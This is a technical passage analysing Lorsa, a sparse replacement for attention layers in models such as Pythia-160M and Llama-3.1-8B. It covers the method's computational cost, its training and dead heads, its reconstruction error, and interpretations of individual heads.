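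This may be why some groups have no common theme. He and colleagues cite these groups as evidence that the members are separate heads, but the groups could equally count against the method. Attention superposition in an original head also looks like unrelated heads sharing one attention pattern, and Lorsa is supposed to remove that superposition.

Sharing a QK pair can cause problems. Suppose one head reads names and another reads numbers, and their shared QK pair gives names and numbers equally high scores and everything else a negligible score. The name head has a value of 6 at any name and 0 at any number.

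| Earlier text contains | Attention to the name | Name head, shared QK pair | Name head, own QK pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One name | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| One name, one number | ½ | 3 | 6 |
| One name, two numbers | ⅓ | 2 | 6 |

With the shared pair, each additional number lowers the name head's activation, although numbers are irrelevant to it. As with head B in the earlier example, the z pattern would not show why the activation dropped. With enough numbers, the head would also fall out of the top K. If the name head had its own QK pair, it could ignore numbers.

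Sharing does not always cause this kind of interference. If the shared pattern attends only to the previous token, a head for "can" and a head for "make" can both use it, because the values at that token determine which head responds. A group without a common theme may therefore still have a sensible pattern, but checking this requires looking at its queries and keys.

He and colleagues list the shared QK circuits as a significant limitation and say that the sharing raises doubts about whether one can understand each head independently.

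OpenMOSS now highly recommends initialising all four sets of weights from the original layer. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes the procedure for values and outputs. It assigns the same number of Lorsa heads to each original head, takes their value vectors from the directions that the original head actively uses, and passes these through its OV circuit to get the output directions. Training then starts very close to the original heads, with their value dimensions separated. The result with frozen queries and keys suggests that a Lorsa layer can fit fairly well even if its query and key weights stay near that starting point.

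The description as sparse value dimensions is accurate, and the replies do not refute it. They do show that Lorsa does more than decompose each original head's values, since it can learn new patterns and fit all the groups together. A Lorsa head is a well-separated unit in what it moves, but it shares its attention pattern with the rest of its group, so an explanation of that pattern has to fit the other 63 or 127 heads as well.

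### Parameters and computation

Each attention layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 42 million parameters, so the Lorsa layer is 12.8 times as large. He and colleagues put the original layer at 67 million, which would make the Lorsa layer eight times as large, but they count separate keys and values for each of the 32 heads. The model uses grouped-query attention, with only eight sets of keys and values. Replacing all 32 attention layers with Lorsa takes about 17 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as the entire model has. An SAE with the same number of features would need half as many parameters as Lorsa, because it has no queries and keys.

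The top-K step saves very little computation, even though it keeps only 128 of 32,768 heads. The layer has to compute every head's activation to find the largest ones, so it needs every query, key, value and attention pattern at every token. Only the last step, which multiplies activations by output directions, can skip the dropped heads.

The next table gives estimated multiplications per token for one layer of Llama and a text of 1,024 tokens, in which a token attends to about 512 others on average. The estimates come from arithmetic on the published configuration, not from measurements.

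| Step | Original layer | Lorsa layer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 21 million | 268 million |
| Values | 4 million | 134 million |
| Attention scores | 2 million | 17 million |
| Weighted averages | 2 million | 17 million |
| Output | 17 million | 0.5 million |
| Total | 46 million | 437 million |

The Lorsa layer needs about nine and a half times as many multiplications as the original attention layer. If it kept all its heads, the output step would need 134 million multiplications and the total would be 570 million, so top-K saves less than a quarter of the total. Much of the remaining computation goes into heads that are rarely active.

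Keeping few heads active leaves people fewer heads to examine at each token. Someone studying a single head on a given text can compute its activation with little work, from one QK pair and one value vector. They have to run the whole layer to find out whether that head is among the top K, which they would not need to do with a JumpReLU layer.

### Memory and training time

The attention patterns take up a lot of memory during training, and the Lorsa layer has eight times as many of them as the original attention layer in both published configurations. OpenMOSS warns that storing them makes Lorsa need more memory than an SAE, and advises users to reduce the batch size or spread the work over several processors.

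The Qwen3-1.7B example processes 16 texts of 2,048 tokens at a time and uses 32-bit numbers. With its 16 QK pairs, one copy of the attention patterns takes about 4.3 gigabytes. With the 512 pairs that the manual suggests as a starting point, it would take 137 gigabytes, but an A100, a common Nvidia data-centre processor, has at most 80. The memory limit may be why the example has so few pairs, although the only reason the manual gives for using fewer is to save parameters.

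The weights are easier to fit in memory. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser for such models, requires storing each weight, its gradient and two further numbers. At 32 bits each, a Lorsa layer for Llama takes 8.6 gigabytes. It would take about 550 gigabytes if the heads did not share queries and keys.

The library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists head parallelism alongside the more common data and model parallelism as ways to split a layer across processors. A Lorsa layer divides naturally by heads because each group of heads that shares query-key weights can be computed independently until the top-K step, which compares activations across groups.

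Figures for training time are scarce. An unofficial online summary of the ICLR version of the paper by He and colleagues gives about two A100 hours per layer for Pythia-160M and about 24 for Llama-3.1-8B. The summary seems to be machine-written, so its figures may be unreliable, but the one for Llama is possible. Training one Lorsa layer on the 800 million tokens that He and colleagues used takes roughly $2\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations if the backward pass takes twice as many as the forward pass. An A100 at its peak 16-bit speed would do this in just under two hours. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed, and 32-bit numbers slow them down further.

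If the figures are right, training Lorsa on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M takes about a day on one A100, and on all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B about a month. The layers can be trained independently, so 32 A100s could train the full set for Llama in about a day.

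## Training the replacement and keeping its heads active

The layers can train separately because the objective for each one involves only that layer. He and colleagues run text through the original model, which stays unchanged, record the layer's inputs and outputs, and adjust the Lorsa weights to minimise the mean squared error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_i\,\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2 .$$

Here $y_i$ is the original layer's output at token $i$, $\hat y_i$ is Lorsa's output, and the average runs over the tokens of the training text.

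### What the loss leaves out

The loss has no sparsity term. Many earlier SAEs needed one, usually an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of all feature strengths to the loss. An L1 penalty also weakens features that ought to be strong, and researchers have to try several penalty weights to get the number of active features they want. With top-K, they set that number directly by choosing $K$.

The loss has no term for attention patterns either. This is an advantage if each original pattern is a compromise among several units, because rewarding Lorsa for copying the patterns would preserve the compromise. But the loss cannot distinguish between different ways of producing the same output. Suppose a text mentions Alice twice and the original head fetches her name from the first mention. A Lorsa head that fetches it from the second mention may produce the same output, even though its z pattern points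 to a token that the original model did not use.

The loss also doesn't measure whether the model still predicts the same next token. Squared error weights all directions equally, even though some affect later layers more than others. An error of length 2 along a direction that no later layer uses adds 4 to the loss, while an error of length 0.5 along the direction that determines the next token adds 0.25. Researchers therefore check predictions separately by putting the replacement into the model and measuring how much the model's own loss rises.

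Each Lorsa layer trains only on inputs from the intact model. If someone replaces several layers at once, the later ones receive inputs that contain errors from the earlier ones, and they were not trained on such inputs.

### Data, settings and newer losses

For each of their two models, He and colleagues drew 800 million tokens from SlimPajama, an English corpus of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, which they report is enough for training to converge. They cut the texts to 256 tokens for Pythia-160M and 1,024 for Llama-3.1-8B. This limit matters more for Lorsa than for an SAE, because the Lorsa heads for Pythia could attend at most 255 tokens back during training. Any claim about how they behave over longer distances is an extrapolation.

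Wang, Ge and colleagues give fuller settings in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* for a Lorsa layer that replaces layer 15 of Llama. All five authors also worked on the original Lorsa paper. They used texts of up to 2,048 tokens. If their batch size counts tokens, each training step used 32,768 tokens and training took about 24,400 steps. The learning rate rose over the first 500 steps, then stayed constant until the last fifth of training, when it fell to 1% of its peak.

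The OpenMOSS library now also allows other losses. According to its page on PyPI, users can combine Lorsa with a plain ReLU as well as with the selection rules described earlier, and can add an L1 or a tanh penalty. With ReLU or JumpReLU, nothing fixes the number of active heads, so the loss needs some such term. Anthropic's interpretability team described a loss with a tanh penalty in January 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online journal. In the notation of a Lorsa head, it is

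$$\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2+\lambda_S\sum_h\tanh\!\big(c\,|z^h|\,\lVert w_o^h\rVert\big)+\lambda_P\sum_h\mathrm{ReLU}\!\big(e^{t}-z^h\big)\lVert w_o^h\rVert .$$

The tanh function levels off at one, so the middle term roughly counts the active heads and puts little pressure on those that are already strong. The last term is a small penalty on heads that stay below the threshold $e^t$. It pushes these heads towards the threshold, which plain top-K training does not do.

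### Most heads never activate

He and colleagues report that most heads in their Lorsa layers are inactive, even after they searched over training settings. Most features in their SAEs on attention outputs were also dead, whereas SAEs of the same size on MLP outputs or the residual stream have few dead features if configured properly. The head counts given earlier therefore overstate how many units the method finds.

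Wang and colleagues call a feature dead if it never activates over 10 million tokens, so a head that activates only rarely is not dead. With 128 of 32,768 heads active per token, an average head in the Llama layer would activate about 39,000 times over that many tokens.

The top-K step explains why a dead head tends to stay dead. Write $e_i=y_i-\hat y_i$ for the error at token $i$. If head $h$ is among the top K there, the gradients of the squared error with respect to its two vectors are

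$$\frac{\partial \lVert e_i\rVert^2}{\partial w_o^h}=-2\,z_i^h\,e_i,\qquad \frac{\partial \lVert e_i\rVert^2}{\partial w_v^h}=-2\,(w_o^h\cdot e_i)\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\,x_j .$$

A head outside the top K gets no gradient for what it reads or writes, so if it is never selected, neither changes. Its attention pattern can still change, because it shares query-key weights with the other heads in its group, and those weights continue to receive gradients through them. This might cause the head to be selected, but only by chance.

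### The effective rank of attention outputs

The gradients do not explain why dead heads are so common in attention layers in particular. Wang and colleagues propose that attention outputs occupy too little of the available space. To measure this, they collect 10 million output vectors, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ of the resulting matrix. Each singular value is proportional to the standard deviation of the outputs along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

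$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

In four dimensions, four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. The values 8, 1, 1 and 0 give about 1.9, although three of them are nonzero.

The effective rank of attention outputs is around 60% of the full dimension, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In layer 15 of Llama, the attention output has an effective rank of 2,523 out of 4,096. When Wang and colleagues deleted this output, the model's loss rose, and restoring only the strongest 39% of its directions reversed more than 99% of that increase. The same recovery takes over 95% of the directions for MLP outputs and the residual stream. They attribute much of the compression to the output matrix and suggest that different heads write to overlapping spaces.

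The gap in effective rank between attention and MLP outputs is consistent across the listed models, but the gap between attention outputs and the residual stream is not. The order is reversed in the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, where the attention output has an effective rank of 1,122 and the residual stream 990, and in Qwen3-8B on computer code.

Wang and colleagues compared effective rank with the number of dead features in the SAEs of *Llama Scope* (2024), which were trained on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Sites with a lower effective rank had more dead features. The researchers then trained more SAEs, varying the size and the number of active features. The table gives the share of dead features in the new SAEs with 32,768 features.

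| SAE trained on | Effective rank | 32 active | 64 active | 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention output, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Attention output, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
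| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The difference between attention outputs and the residual stream is large, but effective rank cannot fully explain the share of dead features. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet with 32 active features, one SAE has 45.7% dead features and the other 0.3%. With 128 active features, the SAE for layer 23's attention output has more dead features than the one for layer 15's, even though layer 23's output has a higher effective rank.

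Wang and colleagues call low rank a key cause in their conclusion, but they concede in their discussion of limitations that they found a correlation and have not resolved the mechanism. One plausible mechanism starts with the random initial directions. On average, a random direction in $d$ dimensions has a share $m/d$ of its squared length inside a given $m$-dimensional subspace, which is 19% for the 768 strongest directions of Llama's attention output. A feature that starts slightly better aligned with that subspace activates more often, receives more gradient and improves further, while the others drop out of the top K.

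### Starting from the original heads

Active Subspace Initialisation is meant to give an SAE better starting directions. It projects the random starting directions onto the strongest singular directions of the activations, 768 of them in most of the experiments. Wang and colleagues also tried random subspaces of the same size, but these made the SAEs worse, so the benefit does not come simply from starting in fewer dimensions.

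For Lorsa, they use the head-by-head version outlined earlier. In Llama, its steps are:

1. Divide the 32,768 Lorsa heads equally among the 32 original heads. Each original head gets 1,024 of them, in eight QK-sharing groups.
2. Copy the original head's query and key weights into each of its eight groups.
3. Run text through the model and record $W_V^\top W_V x$, the part of the input that the original head's value matrix picks up. Subtract the mean, find the 128 strongest singular directions, and draw each value vector $w_v$ at random from the space they span.
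4. Pass each value vector through the original head's OV circuit to get the output direction, $w_o=W_O W_V w_v$. Then scale both vectors to length one.

The fourth step ensures that a Lorsa head writes what the original head would have written in response to the same direction. A short calculation shows how well this works. If the value vectors have length one and point evenly in all directions of a 128-dimensional space, the average of $w_v w_v^\top$ is $P/128$, where $P$ is the projection onto that space. Before the output directions are rescaled, the OV matrices of the 1,024 heads add up to

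$$\sum_h w_o^h (w_v^h)^\top = W_O W_V\sum_h w_v^h (w_v^h)^\top\approx\frac{1024}{128}\,W_O W_V=8\,W_O W_V .$$

Here $W_V P=W_V$, because the space contains everything the original head can read. If all the Lorsa heads were active, they would therefore reproduce the original head up to a constant factor. Training has to correct for that factor and, above all, for the top-K step, which turns off most of the heads.

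The third step has a different effect here than in the SAE version. Wang and colleagues use 128 directions because an original head in Llama uses nearly all of its 128 dimensions, and they found that other numbers of directions did not improve the result. The step therefore discards almost nothing that the original head can read, but it excludes the rest of the input space, which is much larger. A random value vector in 4,096 dimensions has about 3% of its squared length in the space that one original head reads. For the whole layer, the share is at most 25%, because Llama's eight sets of values cover no more than 1,024 dimensions. For Lorsa, a poor choice of what to read may matter more than the low rank of the outputs that motivated the method.

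### How much it helps

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure on layer 15 of Llama with 32,768 Lorsa heads. They compared it with plain top-K training and with top-K plus an auxiliary loss, a common remedy for dead features in SAEs. In this experiment, the auxiliary loss trained up to 512 dead heads at a time to predict the error left by the active heads, which gave the dead heads a gradient. It had a weight of 1/32 in the total loss.

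Active Subspace Initialisation gave the lowest reconstruction error for a given number of active heads, and the model's own loss followed a similar trend. Wang and colleagues report a sharp fall in dead heads but do not give the numbers in the text. The result comes from one layer of one model, and they mention repeated runs only for SAEs.

It is also unclear which step is responsible. The random starting weights listed for Lorsa include those for the queries and keys. If the plain top-K layer started from these weights, the comparison changed the attention patterns and the value and output directions at once. In the earlier test by He and colleagues, copying only the query and key weights barely reduced the error. This suggests that the values and outputs were responsible, but He and colleagues did not report how many heads were dead in that test.

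The equivalent experiment with SAEs has exact figures. These are for the same layer, with 32,768 features and 50 active at each token:

| Training method | Dead features | Normalised squared error | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain top-K | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Top-K with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active Subspace Initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

Nearly half of the SAE's features are dead with plain top-K. Active Subspace Initialisation leaves almost none dead but lowers the error by only about 5%, so reviving dead features improves an SAE much less than the number revived might suggest. Having fewer dead features also doesn't reliably mean a better fit. In layer 7, Active Subspace Initialisation had a lower error than the auxiliary loss, even though it left 5,308 features dead and the auxiliary loss left only 98.

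The paper's abstract reports a fall in dead features from 87% to below 1%, but this applies to SAEs with a million features on Llama's attention outputs, not to Lorsa. At that size, the initialisation alone left more dead features than the auxiliary loss did, so the result also required replacing Adam with SparseAdam. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight, and these become outdated while a feature is inactive. When the feature activates again, the outdated averages can cause too large an update, which may deactivate it permanently. SparseAdam updates the averages and the weights only when the feature is active. Wang and colleagues trained their Lorsa layers with ordinary Adam.

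Starting from the original heads may be a drawback, because Lorsa is meant to find units spread over several of them. Every Lorsa head begins as a piece of one original head, and the training loss rewards merging pieces from different heads only if this reduces the error. The comparison covers reconstruction, the model's loss and dead heads, but not how many Lorsa heads end up combining several original ones.

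The initialisation also works only if training is sparse from the beginning. With SAEs, it failed when $K$ started high and decreased during training, and it helped little when a JumpReLU SAE began with many active features. In the JumpReLU case, Wang and colleagues observed that feature directions drift out of the active subspace while many features are active. Lorsa could have the same problem, because the OpenMOSS library has a setting that changes $K$ gradually. The library's Lorsa example should avoid it, because the initial and final $K$ are both 256. For SAEs that need a gradual schedule, Wang and colleagues recommend training on a lower-dimensional projection of the activations until the number of active features reaches its target range, then returning to the full space.

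## How closely the replacement matches the original layer

He and colleagues judge the fit of a Lorsa layer mainly by its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). With $y_i$ for the original layer's output at token $i$, $\hat y_i$ for Lorsa's output and $\bar y$ for the average of the original outputs over all tokens,

$$\mathrm{FVU}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert y_i-\bar y\rVert^2}.$$

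The denominator of FVU does not depend on the replacement, so training to minimize squared error also minimizes FVU. A perfect copy scores 0, a replacement that always outputs the average regardless of the text scores 1, and a worse one scores above 1.

### What an error of 11% means

Suppose a layer has two output dimensions, and a replacement must reproduce four of its outputs, which average to zero. The table compares two replacements, P and Q.

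| Original output | P | Squared error, P | Q | Squared error, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 0 | (2.05, 0) | 0.9 |
| (−3, 0) | (−3, 0) | 0 | (−2.05, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.68) | 0.1 |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, −0.68) | 0.1 |
| Sum | | **2** | | **2** |

The squared lengths of the original outputs add up to 20, so both replacements have an FVU of 10%. P is perfect at two tokens and writes nothing at the other two, so it misses everything the layer does in the second dimension. Q writes in the right direction at every token, with about two thirds of the original strength. Someone looking for the layer's attention units would much prefer Q, even though its FVU is the same as P's.

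The clearest figures for Lorsa are the FVUs of 11.2% to 12.4% from the test of different starting weights. FVU is a ratio of squares, so an FVU of 11% means that the typical error is about a third as long as the output's typical deviation from its average ($\sqrt{0.11}\approx0.33$). The copy is therefore less close than "explains 89% of the variance" makes it sound. These figures may not be typical, because He and colleagues don't name the layer or the model behind them.

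### Errors from layer to layer

He et al. computed the fraction of variance unexplained for Lorsa and for sparse autoencoders on the attention output at every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. Lorsa generally has the higher error. Layers with high error for one method tend to have high error for the other.

The 11% figure may not hold for Llama's middle layers. Assuming the usual normalisation, the SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on layer 15 left about a third of the variance unexplained, and SAEs usually have lower error than Lorsa. The comparison is rough because those SAEs used 50 features per token, while the Lorsa layers for Llama use 128 heads, which should reduce Lorsa's error.

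### Why the SAE has the easier task

Lorsa has a higher loss than an SAE, and He and colleagues consider this reasonable because an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to compute that vector from the layer's input.

One can make this more precise by splitting Lorsa's error in two. Let $P_i$ be the projection onto the space spanned by the output directions of the heads active at token $i$. Lorsa's output lies in that space, leaving aside the constant bias, so by Pythagoras

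$$\lVert y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2=\lVert y_i-P_i y_i\rVert^2+\lVert P_i y_i-\hat y_i\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the error that remains at any activation, because these directions cannot produce that part of the output. The second is the error from activations of the wrong size. For example, suppose the original output is (3, 1) and the only active head writes along (1, 0) with an activation of 2.5. The squared error is $1+0.25$. Changing the activation to 3 would remove the 0.25 but leave the 1, because this head cannot change the second coordinate.

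An SAE with the same direction could compute the 3 with a dot product, because it takes (3, 1) as input. The Lorsa head has to compute the 3 by attending to the right tokens in the right proportions, using an attention pattern it shares with other heads, and summing what it reads from those tokens. Lorsa can also select the wrong heads, which increases the first term.

Lorsa receives the same input as the original layer, so it has all the information required to compute the output. A large second term therefore means that the rank-one heads have failed to reproduce some of the attention computation. An SAE can avoid this error without modelling the computation at all, so its lower FVU is not evidence that it explains attention better. Measuring the two terms separately would show whether Lorsa's error comes mostly from poor output directions or from incorrect activations.

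### More heads or more active heads

To find out how the error depends on the size of the replacement, He and colleagues trained Lorsa layers on layer 3 of Pythia-160M. They varied the number of parameters $N$ and the number of active heads $K$, and compared the loss at convergence with that of top-K SAEs. They describe the result as a joint scaling law similar to one that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted to SAEs in 2024. For a fixed $K$, that law has the form

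$$L(N)=a\,N^{-b}+c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ all depend on $K$. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, while $c$ is a floor that no number of additional features can remove. Lowering the floor requires a larger $K$, which makes the result harder to read because more features are active at each token.

Lorsa's loss was higher than the SAE's here too. Part of the difference may come from plotting loss against the number of parameters, $N$. An SAE feature needs half as many parameters as a Lorsa head, so at equal $N$ the SAE has twice as many directions, in addition to an easier task.

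It is also hard to tell why a larger Lorsa layer has lower error. Under the default sharing, doubling $N$ doubles both the number of heads and the number of distinct attention patterns, and either could help. Many of the new heads may also be dead, in which case the number of live heads grows by less than $N$ does. A study that varied heads and patterns separately and counted only live heads would be easier to interpret.

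The scaling study also covers only one early layer of a small model, which is not a good basis for extrapolation. He et al. found the strongest induction heads of Pythia-160M in layers 4, 5 and 9, so the study leaves out the layers where the model does most of its matching against earlier text. Wang et al. scaled SAEs for Llama from about 16,000 to a million features but kept Lorsa at 32,768 heads.

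### Errors that Lorsa and the SAE share

The errors of the two methods tend to be similar on individual tokens, as well as on average in each layer. He and colleagues compared them in layers 2, 6 and 10 of Pythia-160M. On a sample of 64 tokens, the lengths of the two error vectors tended to rise and fall together. On about 10,000 tokens, the errors also tended to point in similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. The researchers call what both methods miss "dark matter", a term others had already used for what SAEs leave unexplained.

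The errors may agree in length simply because attention's output vectors are much longer at some tokens than at others. If each method missed a tenth of the variance at every token, both errors would be long wherever the output is long, even if the methods missed entirely different parts of it. Dividing each error's length by the output's length at that token would remove this effect.

Agreement in direction is better evidence, but its baseline is above zero. A fully trained layer cannot reduce its loss by scaling its output up or down, so its error is on average perpendicular to its prediction. Measured from the average output, the original output is the prediction plus the error, so the error must point partly along the original output, with a cosine of about $\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}$. If both methods have an FVU of 11%, each error has a cosine of about 0.33 with the original output, and two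 otherwise unrelated errors would have a cosine of about $0.33\times0.33\approx0.11$ with each other. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within 0.04 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 would look significant by comparison but would not be evidence of shared dark matter.

He and colleagues suspect that both methods share a mismatch between sparse dictionary learning and how models represent information. They also suggest that the methods may struggle with very rare features, or with dense or nonlinear components. These explanations lead to different predictions.

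The shared errors may come from rare features. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears only about 80 times in the 800 million training tokens, which may be too few for any head or SAE feature to specialise in it. If rare features are the cause, the errors should occur in scattered, unusual contexts and shrink with more training text and a larger dictionary.

A dense component is present at nearly every token, so more text would not help. The component would either use up some of the $K$ places at every token or be left out at every token. The errors would then concentrate in a few directions, which a singular value decomposition of the error vectors would reveal. Giving both methods a few always-active directions should remove most of the shared error.

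A component is nonlinear in this sense if the model does not represent it as a sum of fixed directions scaled by strengths, for instance if its values lie on a curve. One could test for this by keeping the active heads and their activations but computing the output from them with a small neural network instead of a weighted sum. If the network recovers much of what the weighted sum misses, the activations already contained that information and the linear form caused the error.

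All of these tests need a control for sparsity. One option is a method that isn't sparse, such as projecting the attention output onto its strongest singular directions, using as many as it takes to match Lorsa's FVU. If this method's errors resemble the SAE's as closely as Lorsa's do, the shared errors are not specific to sparse dictionaries. A second control would compare two SAEs trained from different random weights, to show how much agreement to expect when the method is the same.

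Dead features are common in both methods, but they are a less likely cause because reviving them barely improved the SAEs on layer 15 of Llama.

### What happens to the model's predictions

Wang and colleagues also measure how much the model's loss rises when they insert the replacement, because squared error alone does not measure how well the model then predicts text. For SAEs, they measure this over a million tokens.

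For Lorsa, the reported increase in loss follows a trend much like that of the reconstruction error. The exact figures reported are for SAEs on layer 15 of Llama, where the loss rose by 0.0078 to 0.0084. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, this lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by about 0.8%. An SAE can therefore leave almost a third of the variance unexplained and barely change the predictions.

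A small rise in loss may mean that most of the missing variance is unimportant, or that the model hardly needs this layer. Telling these apart requires knowing how much the loss would rise without the layer. If deleting the layer raised the loss by 0.8, a replacement that raised it by 0.008 would recover 99% of the layer's contribution, but only 60% if deleting the layer raised the loss by 0.02. Middle layers of a 32-layer model have many others around them that can partly compensate for an error, so the raw rise in loss makes any single-layer replacement look better than it is.

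In their test, Wang and colleagues insert one module at a time. Likewise, He and colleagues give reconstruction errors layer by layer, but no loss figure for a language model in which Lorsa replaces all the attention layers together. They did replace every layer of a two-layer transformer, using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for the MLPs, but they report the induction circuit they found there and not the loss. OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa layers and transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B into what it calls Complete Replacement Models, released in April 2026 according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page. Neuronpedia's introduction to the combined models gives no figure for how well they predict text.

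The loss increase from replacing one attention layer is a poor guide to the increase from replacing all of them, which can only be measured by replacing them together. If 32 replacements each raised the loss by 0.0078 nats and the effects simply added up, the total increase would be 0.25 nats, and the model would on average give the correct next token 22% less probability. The true increase could be higher, because later replacements would receive inputs distorted by earlier ones, or lower, because some errors might cancel.

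Work on MLP layers gives another reason for caution in judging a replacement by its FVU. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared transcoders with a much simpler replacement, the original MLP with only its most active neurons kept, around 50 per token. On Gemma 3 4B, this pruned MLP did badly at first, with an FVU above 1. After they trained one linear map to correct its output, its FVU was still substantially higher than the transcoders', but the model's predictions were closer to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Further additions to the pruned MLP lowered the FVU without improving the predictions. The same overall pattern appeared in other models.

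Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. Their comparison slightly favours the neurons, because they trained the correcting map on both KL divergence and reconstruction, whereas transcoders are normally trained on reconstruction alone. Even so, the neurons preserved the model's predictions better despite their larger reconstruction error, so a lower FVU does not always mean that a replacement preserves predictions better.

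They tested only MLPs, and the result may not carry over to attention. MLP neurons are natural units to prune, whereas the value dimensions of an original attention head are arbitrary until something like Lorsa's top-K step fixes them. A comparable baseline for attention might keep the few original heads that write the longest vectors at each token, then train a linear map on their sum. If this baseline preserved the model's predictions better than Lorsa did, Lorsa's lower FVU would be a weak argument for using Lorsa.

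The number of active features also complicates such comparisons. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four kinds of MLP transcoder on 100 prompts by their replacement score. This score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the predicted token that flows only through learned features, not error terms. The JumpReLU version had the worst FVU but the second-best score. It used 452 features per token, compared with 360 for the top-scoring version, and the paper attributes its rank to the extra paths these features provide. Comparisons between Lorsa layers therefore need to report $K$ alongside FVU and the rise in loss.

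## What individual heads were found to do

A Lorsa layer could match the original output closely and still consist of heads nobody can describe. He et al. therefore examined individual heads in Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. They either started from a head and collected the texts that activate it, or started from a task and searched for the heads that affect the model's answer.

### Finding and reading a head

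To interpret a head, the researchers run it on 100 million tokens of held-out text and keep the 16 tokens where its activation is highest. The z pattern then shows which earlier tokens each of these activations came from. This is a very small sample, since an average Lorsa head in Pythia is active at one token in 96, or about a million of the 100 million. The head's weaker activations may follow a different rule from the strongest ones.

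Path patching was used to find the Lorsa heads behind a particular behaviour. This method removes one head's output while the model processes a prompt and measures how much the prediction changes. The effect can spread through the residual stream and the MLP layers, but the outputs of all other attention heads stay fixed, so the measured change excludes any influence the head has on where later heads attend.

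Path patching also misses heads that affect the prediction only through later attention heads, because it blocks that route. In the "Harry Potter" example, a head in an earlier layer has to record at "Potter" that the previous token was "Harry". A later head then uses this record to make the prediction at the second "Harry". Path patching can find the later head, which performs the last step of induction, but not the earlier one.

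The second search method is an attribution score, which multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the target token's logit (its score before the final softmax). Since a Lorsa head writes $z^h w_o^h$, the score is

$$\mathrm{attr}_h=z^h\,(w_o^h\cdot g),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the attention output. If a head has an activation of 3.7 and each unit along its output direction raises the logit by 0.5, its score is 1.85. This estimates how far the logit would fall without the head. One backward pass gives the scores of all heads, whereas path patching needs a separate run for each. The estimate is less reliable for large changes, because it assumes that the logit responds in a straight line.

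For some prompts, He and colleagues used the difference between two logits or two probabilities instead. Using probabilities can make an important head look unimportant. The slope of a token's probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but about 0.01 at 99%. The same contribution to the logit therefore scores about 25 times lower at 99% than at 50%.

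### The induction head for "you"

He et al. give their fullest description of an induction head in layer 5 of Pythia-160M that predicts "you". To find out what each part of the head responds to, they trained SAEs on the Lorsa layer's inputs and outputs and looked for the features most closely related to each part. In the table, X stands for a word that often comes before "you", such as "with", "thank" or "do".

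| Part of the head | Related features | How they measured the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "Current token is X" | Change in attention after removing the feature |
| Key | "Previous token is X" and "current token is 'you'" | Change in attention after removing the feature |
| Value | "Current token is 'you'" or "'your'" | Cosine similarity with $w_v$ |
| Output | "Say 'you'", which raises the logit of "you" | Cosine similarity with $w_o$ |

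If a text contains "thank you" and later "thank" again, the query at the second "thank" matches the key at the earlier "you". The value vector detects "you", and the output raises the probability of several spellings of "you".

The key's preference for "you" is surprising, because this head shares its query and key weights with 63 others. A general induction pattern would be enough, since the value vector already filters out words other than "you". The preference may partly reflect how He and colleagues measured it. They removed features only at tokens where this head was active and recorded the largest change in attention over a million tokens. At those tokens the attended word is usually "you", so the measurement can't be used to tell whether the pattern would go to "me" just as readily. If the other 63 heads were induction heads for "me", "him" and so on, the pattern would be general and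 only the value and output would be specific to "you".

He and colleagues attribute the Lorsa head for "you" almost equally to two original heads, 5.0 and 5.7 (layer 5, heads 0 and 7). These two heads contribute much less equally to induction overall, which the researchers measured for each original head using path patching. Head 5.0 has by far the highest score, at 4.00, while head 5.7 comes third with 0.62.

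Perhaps head 5.7 handles induction for only a few words, including "you". Or the two measures may disagree because the split compares what the original heads write, while the path-patching score measures the effect on predictions. Patching both heads on texts where the next word is "you" would help decide between these explanations. Either way, someone who studied only head 5.0 would miss about half of what the layer writes for this unit.

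### Known types in narrower form

Researchers had already described several types of attention head by studying original heads on prompts designed for one task. He et al. found versions of these types among Pythia's Lorsa heads.

| Type | What it does | Lorsa example |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | Predicts the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one | Layer 5: last names |
| Successor | Predicts the next item in an ordered series | Layer 6, head 2,814: the number after the previous one |
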